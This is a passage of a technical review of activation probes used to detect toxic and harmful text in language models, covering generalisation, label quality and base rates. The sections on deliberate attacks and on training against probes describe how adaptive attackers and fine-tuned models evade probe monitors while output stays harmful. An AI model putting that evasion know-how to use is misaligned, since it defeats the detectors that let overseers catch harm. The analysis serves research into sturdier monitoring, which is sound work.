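Training rewards a probe for using anything that separates the two sets of texts, whether or not it has to do with toxicity. Suppose one unit responds to insults, with a d′ of 1 between toxic and non-toxic comments. Another responds to politics, with a d′ of 2, because most of the toxic comments in this dataset come from political arguments. If the two units are independent and equally variable, the best weights are 1 for the insult unit and 2 for the politics unit. The table gives the AUROC on the original data and on two new datasets:

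| Detector | Original data | Politics equally common in both classes | Politics mostly in non-toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult unit | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Politics unit | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Both, with the best weights | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

The combination is the best detector on the original data, but on both new datasets it is worse than the insult unit alone. A single unit isn't necessarily safer, because a researcher who picked the unit with the highest AUROC would have chosen the politics unit, which does even worse than the combination on new data.

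A whole-layer probe has thousands of weights and can use many such cues at once, including topic, length, punctuation and vocabulary. Researchers often call these cues spurious features because they correlate with the label in one dataset but not in general. A held-out part of the same dataset has the same cues, so testing on it cannot reveal whether the probe relies on them. The tests of SIREN have the same limitation.

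### New datasets

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one for each kind of harmful request in a public dataset, such as racial hate, weapons and employment scams. Each probe learned from ten harmful prompts and ten ordinary instructions. To test the probes on unfamiliar data, the researchers took the highest of the 55 scores for each of 100 harmful requests from another dataset, HarmBench, and 100 school maths problems.

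| Where the probes read | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Residual stream | 0.89 | 0.60 |

Attention outputs are the vectors that the attention blocks add to the residual stream. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50 on the unfamiliar data, so the probes lost most of their advantage over chance. Maths problems are also about the easiest harmless texts to classify. The residual-stream probes usually classified them as safe, and most of their errors were harmful requests that they also classified as safe.

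Scores on familiar data were high at almost every layer, so a researcher who used them to choose a layer would have had little reason to prefer the middle ones. On HarmBench, however, the attention-output probes did much better in the middle layers than in the early or late ones.

The scores on familiar data are also rather uncertain. Shah and colleagues set aside 10% of the data for testing. If they split the data by prompt, each probe was tested on two prompts. If they split it by token, parts of the same prompt could appear in both the training and test data, which would make the test easier.

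Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of failure. The probes may no longer rank harmful texts above harmless ones, or they may still rank them well but score all the new texts lower, so that few pass the threshold. AUROC on the unfamiliar data would help tell these failures apart.

The probes seem to have learned features other than harm. On 300 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the highest-scoring words for employment scams included "priority" and "website". The top words for weapons included "the" and "Halifax", and both also ranked near the top for data theft. A word's activations depend on the words before it, so "the" may have scored highly in a sentence about terrorism, but it is hard to see why "Halifax" would indicate both weapons and data theft.

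Combining the 55 probes may also add less than one would expect from so many. Shah and colleagues conclude that the various kinds of harm share nearly one direction, because in all but one layer a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the probes' weight vectors. If the vectors all had the same length and the same angle to one another, any two would need a cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular.

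In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, ten toxicity probes trained on different samples of 500 texts had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. Probes for racial hate and tax planning would not be expected to be much more alike than that, so their higher similarity calls for caution. All 55 probes in that study contrast questions from one dataset with instructions from another, so the direction they share may partly reflect how the two datasets differ. The two studies also prepared their activations differently, which affects cosine similarity.

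When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe was still highly accurate. The layer therefore holds usable information outside the removed direction, although some of it may again reflect the datasets rather than harm.

### Does a smaller space generalise better?

One remedy for a probe that has too many ways to fit its training data is to limit the directions it can use. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tried this for deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but not for toxicity, in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*

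Researchers first told Llama-3.2-3B to answer a set of questions as different characters, such as a spin doctor, a fact checker, a flatterer or a blunt adviser. They averaged the activations over each character's answers to get one vector per character, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first direction cleanly separated the harmful characters from the harmless ones.

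For each text in their ten test datasets, the researchers measured how far its activations pointed along the top three directions. They trained one probe on these three numbers and another on the full activation vector, then tested both on every dataset. The three-number probes did better in most cases where the training and test data came from different datasets, and worse in some cases where they came from the same one. This would be expected if the full probes rely on cues specific to each dataset.

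The size of the benefit is harder to judge. Some of the test sets have only 22 to 40 texts. With 40 texts, half of them positive, an AUROC of 0.70 has a sampling error of about 0.08, so single comparisons mean little. Both kinds of probe used the same default penalty on large weights. A stronger penalty would also have limited the full probe, and might have closed part of the gap.

Like the latents of a sparse autoencoder, each of the three numbers draws on every unit in the layer. The method bases its choice of weights mostly on the characters rather than on the labelled dataset. In the earlier example, this would help if the characters differed in how insulting they were but not in how much they talked about politics.

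### New wording

XSTest is a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, written to use the same alarming words in both classes. It includes the harmful request "How can I kill a person?" and the safe question "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a program written in the Python programming language.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used XSTest to test whether probes detect anything beyond words. The probes read one layer of the residual stream, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. For comparison, Tsatsos trained the same type of classifier on short character sequences from the text alone. Every test used a kind of prompt that neither the probes nor the text classifier had seen in training.

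The second test set came from OR-Bench. It contains 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are benign and 655 toxic ones, according to the benchmark's own moderation. The text classifier had an AUROC of 0.73 on XSTest and 0.64 on OR-Bench. The table shows how the probes compared:

| Model | Probe AUROC, XSTest | Lead over text | Probe AUROC, OR-Bench | Lead over text | Benign but alarming prompts flagged |
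|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 29% |

On XSTest the probes clearly used information that the text classifier could not. On OR-Bench they lost much of their lead over the classifier in three of the four models, and for Llama the difference could be due to chance. The probes flagged 59–81% of the toxic prompts but at most 3% of ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips. They were therefore much better at recognising a dangerous subject than a harmful request. Part of the error may come from the labels, since OR-Bench's moderation is not an independent standard of harm.

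Words like "kill" appear in both classes of XSTest, so a probe trained on it gains little by relying on them. With only 450 training prompts, however, XSTest covers just some of the ways a harmless request can sound dangerous. A probe can learn to discount those and still react to others. Tsatsos also cites an earlier study by Wang and colleagues (2026), in which simple word counts detected malicious prompts as well as probes did, and both failed on new data.

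Rewording can also hide harm, as in the attacks disguised as stories that the Gemini probes often missed.

### New versions of the model

Developers often replace a model with a successor trained from the same base. If probes stopped working each time, operators would have to collect labelled texts and train new probes for every release. Tsatsos tested whether retraining is necessary by applying each base model's probe, unchanged, to two successors. These were the developer's chat model and a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on about 800,000 examples produced with its stronger R1 model.

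Tsatsos measured how much the models had changed by tracking the difference between their average activations on unsafe and safe prompts. The direction of this difference rotated by 31 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and by 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models. Yet the probes' AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench.

A rotation of 30 degrees sounds large, but it costs a probe little. If the two classes form round clouds of equal size and rotation is the only change, then:

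d′ after the change = d′ of a newly trained probe · cos θ

Here θ is the angle of rotation. The cosine of 30 degrees is about 0.87, so a probe that could have reached an AUROC of 0.93 would still reach 0.90 after a rotation of that size. In the distilled models, the probes kept between 88% and 98% of the available d′, more than this formula predicts. A probe's score depends only on movement along its own weight vector, so part of the rotation may have been in directions that the probe ignores.

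Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety. Tsatsos built 38 of these from properties such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and they rotated by similar amounts. The angle of rotation did not predict how much AUROC would change, so one has to test an old probe on the new model to find out whether it still works.

It is unclear how far the transfer results generalize, because all four model families build on Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 and the distilled models all come from one developer's method. Each probe also read only one layer, so the experiment does not show whether reading several layers would make transfer more reliable.

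### When the ranking survives and the threshold does not

AUROC stays the same if every score rises or falls by the same amount. In the earlier example with six short texts, adding 1 to each score leaves the AUROC at 0.78. But if the threshold stays at 1.0, the detector would flag all six texts instead of three.

Similarly, the AUROC barely changed when Tsatsos moved the probes to the distilled models. But the probes flagged 38–68% of benign prompts that sound alarming, up from 29–42%, an increase that an operator checking only the AUROC would have missed.

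Changing the dataset had an even larger effect on the threshold. Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest and then applied it to OR-Bench, where it caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts because they received lower scores than the unsafe prompts in XSTest. Resetting the threshold would catch more of them, but it would also cause more false alarms and require labelled examples of the new data.

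Using more units may not fix this, because a change of dataset may well move many of them in the same direction.

### Deliberate attacks

An attacker who can test many versions of a prompt will look for one that the detector misses. Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), argue that combining several layers makes this harder. Their detector, Sentinel, works as follows:

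1. The researchers train a small nonlinear classifier on each layer, using the activations at the prompt's last token.
2. They keep the layers whose classifiers perform well, and record how each responds to different kinds of rewording.
3. They start with the best layer and add others only if their pattern of responses is sufficiently different.
4. They join the activations of the chosen layers, between five and eight in most models, and train a final classifier on them.

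In Llama-3.1-8B, one kind of rewording left detection high in the early layers but sharply lowered it in the deeper ones, while another lowered it most in the middle layers. No layer withstood every kind of rewording, so a detector that combines several layers may catch toxic content that a single layer misses.

The researchers also simulated an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. When the detector read a single layer, the attacker evaded it every time, after an average of 13 steps. Against the full version, which reads several layers, the attacker succeeded in at most 58% of cases within the 500-step limit. This is direct evidence that reading several layers makes a detector harder to fool, but a success rate of up to 58% is still high, and a better attack might succeed more often.

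In a further test, the attacker also had to keep the activations close to those of a prompt the model would refuse. All of these attempts failed, and Liu and colleagues conclude that Sentinel makes such attacks practically infeasible. But a real attacker would have no reason to accept this extra condition, which makes the attack harder.

The paper's headline claim is that Sentinel keeps over 94% accuracy under attack, but the attacker with full knowledge succeeded far more often than that figure would allow. The figure is closer to Sentinel's average of about 95% on three existing collections of prompts for image generators, many of them sexual. The training data were similar, with sexual image prompts as the harmful examples and AI-written sentences about the pleasures of home life as the harmless ones. A detector could separate these by subject without learning much about harm in general.

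The fourth test set, called Labelled, mixes tweets with other texts and is closest to ordinary toxicity data. Sentinel's accuracy on it was about 84% for all six models in the main comparison. The published precision and recall imply that about 84% of the texts were harmful, so flagging every text would have given the same accuracy. They also imply that Sentinel flagged between 91% and nearly 100% of the harmless texts. Its AUROC was 0.60 to 0.78 in the main results, so its scores partly separated harmful texts from harmless ones, but the threshold it used barely did.

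On a set of 5,000 jailbreak prompts, Sentinel's accuracy was 91%. Other detectors that read activations scored lower, with 72% for JBShield and 67% for both HiddenDetect and GradSafe. Elsewhere, the paper describes the same 91% as the share of prompts flagged, which suggests that the set contained no harmless prompts. If so, a detector could score 100% by flagging every prompt.

The other baselines were Llama Guard 3, the language model's own judgement of the prompt, and a classifier for sexual text. Sentinel beat them on average, but it had the advantage of training on prompts much like those in three of the four test sets. The main comparison leaves out a detector that uses only the best single layer, so it does not show how much the other layers add when nobody is attacking the detector directly.

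### Training a model against its own detector

Developers can also use a probe's score to train the model, by rewarding it for text that the probe classifies as harmless. Training can then increase the reward by making the model write less harmful text, or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects harmful text. The second outcome would leave operators with a model that writes as much harmful text as before and a detector that no longer works.

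In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz tried two ways of using probes to fine-tune Gemma-3-1B. In the first, the model wrote five answers to each toxic comment, and the answers that a probe scored as least and most toxic became the preferred and rejected answers for DPO. In the second, the model learned to imitate toxic comments, with a penalty for activations that the probe scored as toxic. They then evaluated the probes used in training, probes held out from training, and new probes trained on the fine-tuned model.

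| Training | Toxic outputs | AUROC, probes used in training | AUROC, probes kept apart | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier chooses | 11% | – | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DPO, one probe chooses | 14% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| DPO, ten probes choose | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Imitation, no penalty | 38% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Imitation, one probe as penalty | 35% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
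| Imitation, ten probes as penalty | 35% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The untrained model's outputs were toxic 22–23% of the time. DPO with a probe lowered this considerably without making toxicity harder to detect, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that the model has to keep the features that distinguish preferred from rejected answers. A simpler explanation may be that in DPO the probe only chooses between finished answers, so training does not favor changing the activations if the text stays the same. When the probe is used as a penalty instead, training can adjust the activations directly, and that probe did lose a little accuracy.

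Using ten probes reduced toxicity no more than using one. Toxicity seemed to stay more detectable with ten probes after DPO, but not after imitation training. These differences may be noise, because the researchers ran each experiment once. After DPO, only 11 to 15 of the 100 outputs used to measure toxicity were toxic. If the researchers computed AUROC on those same outputs, a score of 0.87 would have a sampling error of about 0.07.

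A larger study, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), found much clearer evasion. The researchers used two models that readily comply with harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusal behaviour. At each training step, they had the model generate text, scored its activations with a probe and adjusted the model directly to lower the score.

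When the probe stayed fixed, its scores soon suggested that the models' answers were no longer harmful, but they still were. Scores had fallen for both harmful and harmless texts, until the harmful ones were also below the threshold. Suppose harmful texts originally score 2, harmless ones −2, and the threshold is 0. If training lowers every score by 4, they score −2 and −6. The two classes are as far apart as before, but the probe flags nothing. A new probe on these models could still separate harmful from harmless text, with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90, about the same as before training.

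Using more probes did not prevent this. In one version, 16 nonlinear probes read the same layer, and a text counted as harmful if any of them flagged it. The model still evaded the probes when they were kept fixed. Refitting them to the model's current activations after every step helped. The models then became much less harmful, and new probes still detected harm about as well as before. In the main Llama comparison, 16 refitted probes gave somewhat better results than one, but changing the number from 1 to 64 made little difference on Mistral.

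Even then, the models rarely refused. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish". Many other answers were incoherent. A new probe scored the recipe as harmless on average but still reacted to the word "bomb".

The detection scores after training are also limited, because the researchers calculated them on labelled texts from existing datasets rather than on the trained models' own writing. The scores show that the models still represent harm in text they read. It is harder to tell whether a probe would catch a model that had learned to disguise harm in what it writes.

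### Single neurons under the same conditions

All of these studies build their detectors from whole activation vectors, taken from one or more layers, and their main comparisons include no single neurons. The evidence for stable expert neurons in *ExpertLens* does not cover toxicity, so it is unclear whether a single neuron would lose more or less accuracy than a whole-layer probe when the data, wording or model changes.

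Tsatsos's experiment would be easy to extend. Each base model has the same architecture as its successors, so every neuron in the base has a counterpart in the same position. Researchers could use XSTest to choose the best neuron and train a probe, then apply both unchanged to OR-Bench and to the successors. If the probe lost more accuracy than the neuron on OR-Bench but not on the successors, the probe's additional units would probably be picking up cues specific to XSTest.

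## What the toxicity labels measure

AUROC, F1 and accuracy measure how well a detector agrees with a set of labels. If the labels contain a systematic mistake, a probe trained on them can learn the mistake and score higher as a result. Single neurons have the same problem because researchers use the labels to choose them.

### How annotators labelled the comments

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes how researchers at Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation labelled an early collection of Wikipedia comments. They asked about personal attacks rather than toxicity, so their figures are only a rough guide to the later Jigsaw data.

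At least ten crowd workers judged each of the 115,737 comments, and a comment counted as an attack if most of them said it was. In a random sample of 37,611 comments, only 0.9% were attacks. To get enough examples for training, the researchers added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, and 16.9% of these comments were attacks. The share of toxic comments in a dataset can therefore depend more on how researchers collected the comments than on how common toxicity is.

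Lu, Xu and colleagues (2023) built the ToxiCN dataset, described in *Facilitating Fine-grained Detection of Chinese Toxic Language*, by searching two Chinese platforms for keywords about gender, race, region and LGBTQ people. They marked every post that contained a word from a list of insults as toxic, and most of these posts kept that label. At least three annotators with linguistics training then reviewed each remaining post, and a majority vote decided its label.

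The word list correctly picked out about half of the toxic posts. A detector trained on ToxiCN therefore partly learns to detect whether a post contains a listed word. A neuron that responds to those words will also score well, whether or not the post attacks anyone. One of the paper's examples of an offensive post is someone swearing in surprise after losing.

### How far annotators agree

The usual measure of agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which *ToxiFrench* (2025), a French toxicity benchmark, defines as:

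κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of texts on which the annotators agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two annotators each call 10% of comments toxic and agree on 90% of all comments. By chance they would agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is only 0.44. By convention, values from 0.4 to 0.6 count as moderate agreement and values from 0.6 to 0.8 as substantial. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to more than two annotators.

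The table includes two other datasets for comparison. *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025) covers sentences from reviews of scientific papers, and *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026) covers songs.

| Texts | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | Is it a personal attack? | 0.45 |
| ToxiCN | Is it toxic? | 0.62 |
| Peer reviews, before discussion | Is it toxic? | 0.55 |
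| Peer reviews, after discussion | Is it toxic? | 0.63 |
| Punjabi songs | Is it toxic? | 0.65 |
| Punjabi songs | Does it contain profanity? | 0.84 |
| Punjabi songs | How severe is it? | 0.57 |

The song annotators agreed much more about profanity than about toxicity in general, probably because a single word can be enough to decide whether a song is profane. If the same is true of other datasets, a neuron that responds to swear words is evaluated against unusually consistent labels.

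Agreement between annotators can be high because of how they were selected, even if the question has no clear answer. For the peer reviews, the researchers had three annotators label 50 sentences and then kept the two who agreed most for the next 300. *Toxic language detection* (2023), a review of Arabic datasets, argues that low agreement should not count as a problem in such a subjective task. It also found that 15 of 54 works with manual labels gave no information about agreement.

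*ToxiREX* (2026) sorts disagreements by cause. Some are mistakes, some involve two answers that are both correct, some follow from an earlier disagreement, and some reflect a difference in perspective. Asking more people helps remove the mistakes, but where perspectives differ, a majority vote hides the minority's view.

Combining annotators works much like combining weak units. If r is the agreement between individuals, the reliability of an average over k of them is roughly:

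reliability = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

The Wikipedia labels may be more reliable than ToxiCN's, even though individual annotators agreed less. Wikipedia's ten annotators, with an agreement of 0.45, give a reliability of about 0.89, while ToxiCN's three, with 0.62, give about 0.83. Averaging across annotators, like averaging across units, does not remove errors they all share.

Wulczyn and colleagues trained text classifiers either on the majority's answer or on the share of annotators who judged the text to be an attack, so that seven votes out of ten became a label of 0.7. Training on shares, which preserve disagreement among annotators, raised the best classifier's AUROC from 0.959 to 0.966, even though the test was to predict the majority's answer. Researchers could train probes on vote shares in the same way.

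### Quotations, reclaimed words and dialect

Three invented sentences show where labels tend to go wrong:

- "He called me an idiot in front of everyone." This is a complaint that quotes an insult.
- "We're queer, and our picnic starts at noon." The speaker uses a reclaimed word about their own group.
- "It would be a shame if something happened to your shop." This is a threat in polite language.

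A detector that responds to individual words would probably flag the first two and miss the third, and some labels would count its flag on the first as correct. The form that Wulczyn and colleagues gave to annotators listed an attack "being reported or quoted" as one kind of attack. In ToxiCN, 913 of the 6,461 toxic posts only report or condemn discrimination. Such posts make up more than half of the toxic posts about regions. A detector is therefore scored as correct when it flags people for describing prejudice against them.

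Other datasets define toxicity differently. According to *ToxiFrench*, some insults labeled toxic in Jigsaw are not toxic under its own guidelines, which are based on whether a text does harm rather than whether it is offensive. The same detector output can therefore be correct on one dataset and wrong on another.

Names of groups cause a related problem. Suppose 10% of training comments are toxic, and a group's name appears in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of the others. Then 40% of the comments that contain the name are toxic, four times the overall rate, so a classifier can reduce its training loss by treating the name as a sign of toxicity. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon et al., 2018) traced false alarms on identity terms to this kind of imbalance. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that annotators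 were more likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive, and that classifiers learned to do the same.

Perspective API, which supplies the labels in several of the studies above, has similar weaknesses. Suau and colleagues cite research from 2017 to 2022 showing that it produces many false positives and is very sensitive to profanity and identity terms. *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) still lists subjective annotation and vague concepts among the core limitations of public Chinese datasets.

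Biased labels can also distort the comparison between neurons and layers. Suppose 10% of the comments labelled toxic are harmless but name a group, and all other labels are correct. A detector that classifies every comment correctly would have an AUROC of 0.95. A detector that also flagged the group's name could reach 1.00 if the name never appeared in comments labelled non-toxic. A whole-layer probe has many more ways to learn such a rule than a single neuron does, so part of its advantage on a biased dataset could come from copying the bias. Researchers could check this by reporting false alarms separately for harmless comments that name a group or use a particular dialect.

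### When another classifier supplies the labels

Having people label everything a model writes is expensive, so researchers often use a classifier instead. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* used a text classifier based on RoBERTa, an older language model, to score each response, and counted scores of 0.5 or more as toxic. A probe trained on these labels learns to predict the classifier's labels. Its AUROC of up to 0.99 shows that it predicts them very well, but doesn't measure how closely the probe or the classifier matches human judgment.

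Suppose a classifier flags 80% of the texts that people consider toxic and 10% of those they consider harmless. A probe that copied its decisions perfectly would have an AUROC of 1.00 against the classifier's labels, but only 0.85 against the labels people gave.

The same RoBERTa classifier measured how toxic the fine-tuned models were. This could have favoured the version of DPO in which that classifier chose the preferred answers. That version had the lowest toxicity rate, but with only 100 test outputs, the difference could also be due to chance.

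Waldis and colleagues use Perspective to score both prompts and continuations, which can make the two look more closely related than they are. If Perspective gives a group's name too high a toxicity score and the model repeats the name from the prompt, both scores will be high even if neither text is toxic.

Suau and colleagues replaced Perspective with a RoBERTa classifier because Google can change Perspective without notice. The two classifiers agree with a kappa of 0.66. Perspective labeled 55.7% of the test texts toxic and the replacement labeled 41.2% toxic, which, together with the kappa, implies that they disagreed on about 17% of texts. In nine out of ten of these cases, Perspective labeled the text toxic and the replacement did not, so the replacement mostly behaves like a more lenient version of Perspective.

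Suau and colleagues also tried six other classifiers, which labeled between 6% and 88% of texts toxic and had kappas with Perspective of 0.01 to 0.47. The replacement may have agreed best with Perspective partly because both were trained on Jigsaw data. Suau and colleagues also used Jigsaw sentences to find their expert neurons, so nearly the same definition of toxicity shaped both the intervention and its evaluation. This makes their human evaluation valuable. Annotators judged AURA's continuation less toxic in 35% of pairs and the original less toxic in 14%.

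The two guard models in Beniwal and Singh's study disagree far more. Before any editing, Llama Guard flagged 0.4% of Gemma's outputs, while PolyGuard flagged 28.2% of them. Even if PolyGuard flagged every output that Llama Guard flagged, their kappa could be no higher than about 0.02. For Qwen, the gap was 42 percentage points. The study recommends using several evaluators, but it collected no human judgments, so its results cannot show which guard model agrees better with them.

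### Text the model reads and text it writes

Most experiments on Jigsaw and ToxiCN use comments that a model reads, and their results may not apply to text it writes. When a model replies to an abusive comment, the activations over its reply can still contain information about the comment, so a detector trained only on comments might flag a polite reply.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* partly avoids this problem by using only toxic comments as prompts. A probe that only detected toxic prompts could not separate toxic replies from harmless ones, although differences in how abusive the prompts are might still help it.

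Models also write differently from commenters. The researchers used a version of Gemma without alignment training because the instruction-tuned version hardly ever gave toxic responses. Toxic text would be similarly rare for an operator monitoring a chatbot with alignment training, and that rarity makes even a good detector's flags unreliable.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a detector flags 90% of toxic texts and 5% of harmless ones. The share of its flags that are correct, its precision, depends on p, the share of texts that are toxic:

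precision = 0.90p / (0.90p + 0.05(1 − p))

The table shows what happens with 10,000 texts:

| Share of texts that are toxic | Toxic texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

If the scores are normally distributed, the detector's AUROC is about 0.98 in every row. AUROC compares one toxic text with one harmless text, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of each. It is useful for comparing detectors across datasets, but it doesn't show how many flags a moderator would have to dismiss.

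With a stricter threshold, a larger share of the detector's flags would be correct, but it would miss more toxic texts. If the same detector flagged only 0.1% of harmless texts, it would catch about 43% of toxic ones. With 1% of texts toxic, about 81% of its flags would then be correct.

The share of a classifier's flags that are wrong depends on how common attacks are. A classifier by Wulczyn and colleagues had an AUROC of about 0.97, and they set its threshold so that false alarms and misses were equally common on random Wikipedia comments. It flagged only 0.34% of harmless comments, but 37% of its flags were wrong, and it missed 37% of the attacks. With the same error rates on comments by blocked users, where attacks are much more common, only about 3% of its flags would have been wrong.

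### What a score of 0.9 means

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often texts with those scores are toxic. For example, about 90% of the texts that score about 0.9 should be toxic. Researchers can check this by grouping texts with similar scores and counting how many in each group are toxic.

AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A probe trained on equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts may be well calibrated on similar data but far too confident where toxicity is rare. If only the share of toxic texts changes, its scores can be corrected using odds, meaning the probability that a text is toxic divided by the probability that it is not:

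corrected odds = odds from the probe · (odds of toxicity in use / odds of toxicity in training)

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If half the training texts were toxic but only 1% of texts in use are, the corrected odds are 9 × (1/99), or 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%. The correction does not work if the toxic or harmless texts in use differ from those in the training data, as they often do.

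The meaning of a calibrated score also depends on the labels. Wulczyn and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on vote shares predicts what share of annotators would call a comment an attack, while one trained on majority labels predicts whether most of them would. If 70% of all possible annotators would call a comment an attack, the first classifier should score it 0.7 and the second about 0.85, the chance that at least six of ten randomly chosen annotators would call it an attack.

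*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* uses "calibrated" in another sense, to mean choosing the threshold with the highest accuracy on 50 samples. At the untrained model's usual rate of toxic output, about 11 of the 50 would be toxic, which is very few for setting a threshold.

### Do activations add anything to the text?

A model computes its activations from the text, so a good enough classifier that reads the same text could in principle match any probe. If an operator already runs the model, a probe takes less extra compute than a separate classifier. It may also need fewer labelled examples, because the model has already learned about language. But neither advantage means a probe will be more accurate.

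The probe-based fine-tuning study used toxicity as a test case for problems such as deception, which may be hard to detect from the text alone. Probes were not expected to beat a text classifier at reducing toxicity, because toxicity is easy to detect from the text itself.

Simple text classifiers can do very well. Wulczyn and colleagues built one that used only short sequences of characters and no language model. It reached an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.95 for three annotators together. The best single neurons that Suau and colleagues found reached 0.85 to 0.90 on Jigsaw. These scores are not directly comparable because the labels and samples differ, but they show that a high AUROC alone does not justify looking inside a model.

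Lu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT as an ordinary text classifier on ToxiCN and reached a recall of about 80%. In Shaik and colleagues' comparison, clustering the layers of Chinese BERT reached 60% on the same dataset without using the labels, so a detector could still improve a lot.

Tsatsos compared probes with a character-based classifier on harmful requests, and the probes' AUROC was 0.03 to 0.20 higher. A similar test for toxicity would train a text classifier, a single-neuron detector and a whole-layer probe on the same texts, then test them on another dataset at a low false-alarm rate. It should also include a detector that combines the text classifier's score with the probe's. If the combined detector clearly beat the text classifier alone, the activations would contain useful information that the text classifier had missed.

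A test of whether a probe can beat the RoBERTa classifier would need labels from people, because the classifier would get a perfect score against its own labels.

Activations may be more useful for predicting what a model is about to write, because that depends on the model as well as the prompt. The right baseline for this task is a text classifier trained on the same prompts, with labels based on how that model continued them.
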